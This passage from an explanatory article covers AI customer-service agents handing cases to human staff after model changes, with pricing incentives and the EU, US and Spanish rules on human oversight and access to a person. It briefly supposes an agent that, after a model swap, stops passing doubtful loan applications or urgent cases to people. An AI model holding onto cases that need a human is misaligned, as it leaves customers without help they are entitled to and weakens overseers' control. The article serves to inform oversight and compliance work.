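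The buyer can also pay the same price for a correct handoff as for a resolution, and nothing for a needless one. The vendor then has no financial reason to keep a case that needs a human. Somebody still has to decide which handoffs were correct, but here too an audited sample is enough to estimate the bill.

### What the law requires

No general law requires an agent to keep the same handoff rate when its model changes, but several rules can apply, depending on what the agent decides.

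| Rule | Whom it binds | Does it reach a change in handoffs? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, human oversight (Articles 14 and 26) | Providers and users of high-risk systems | Yes, if people can no longer oversee the system effectively |
| EU AI Act, substantial modification (Articles 3, 25 and 43) | The provider, or whoever makes the change | Sometimes, if nobody planned for the change and it affects compliance |
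| US predetermined change control plans | Makers of AI-enabled medical devices that choose to have one | Yes, if the plan covers it |
| EU data protection law (GDPR, Article 22) | The organisation responsible for the decision | Yes, if the agent alone makes certain serious decisions |
| EU Directive 2023/2673 | Firms selling financial services to consumers at a distance | Yes, if a customer who asks can't reach a person |

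The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems cover uses such as credit scoring and some insurance decisions, but not ordinary shop refunds. The duties were due to start in August 2026. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the Council agreed to delay them until 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

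Article 14 requires the provider of a high-risk system to design it so that people can understand its limits, override it and stop it. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign competent people to oversee it. Neither article sets a handoff rate, but if the oversight plan for a lending agent depends on the agent passing doubtful applications to staff, a model that stops doing so could undermine the plan.

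The Act defines a substantial modification as a change that was not foreseen in the original conformity assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. Such a change requires a new assessment, and a company that substantially modifies somebody else's high-risk system takes on the provider's duties. Swapping the lending agent's model could count as a substantial modification, but a swap that the provider planned and tested for may not. The firm responsible for the system may not know about a silent change. Article 25 helps by requiring the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs, and that agreement is a good place for a notice clause.

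The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has the closest legal equivalent to a release gate. A manufacturer can ask it to authorise a predetermined change control plan, which describes the planned changes, how the manufacturer will test them and what risks they carry. If the FDA agrees, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission. A plan for a symptom checker could set a minimum share of urgent cases that must reach a clinician after every model update. The plan wouldn't cover an unannounced change to the model, because the manufacturer has to test each change before making it. An agent that only books appointments probably isn't a medical device, so it couldn't use such a plan.

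Consumers have only limited rights to reach a person. Under the GDPR, people can generally demand human intervention when a permitted, fully automated decision has legal or similarly serious effects on them. Refusing a loan would usually qualify, but refusing to refund a coffee grinder probably wouldn't. Since 19 June 2026, Directive 2023/2673 has let consumers who deal with a chatbot or similar tool ask for a person before they buy a financial service, and in justified cases afterwards.

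Some national rules go further. Spain's customer-service law of December 2025 entitles callers who ask for a person to speak to one, and it gave large companies a year to adapt. These duties fall on the company that serves the customer, which can't escape them by blaming the builder or the model provider. The company should therefore include every legally protected request for a human among the reserved cases in its test set, where the sample clause allows no misses.
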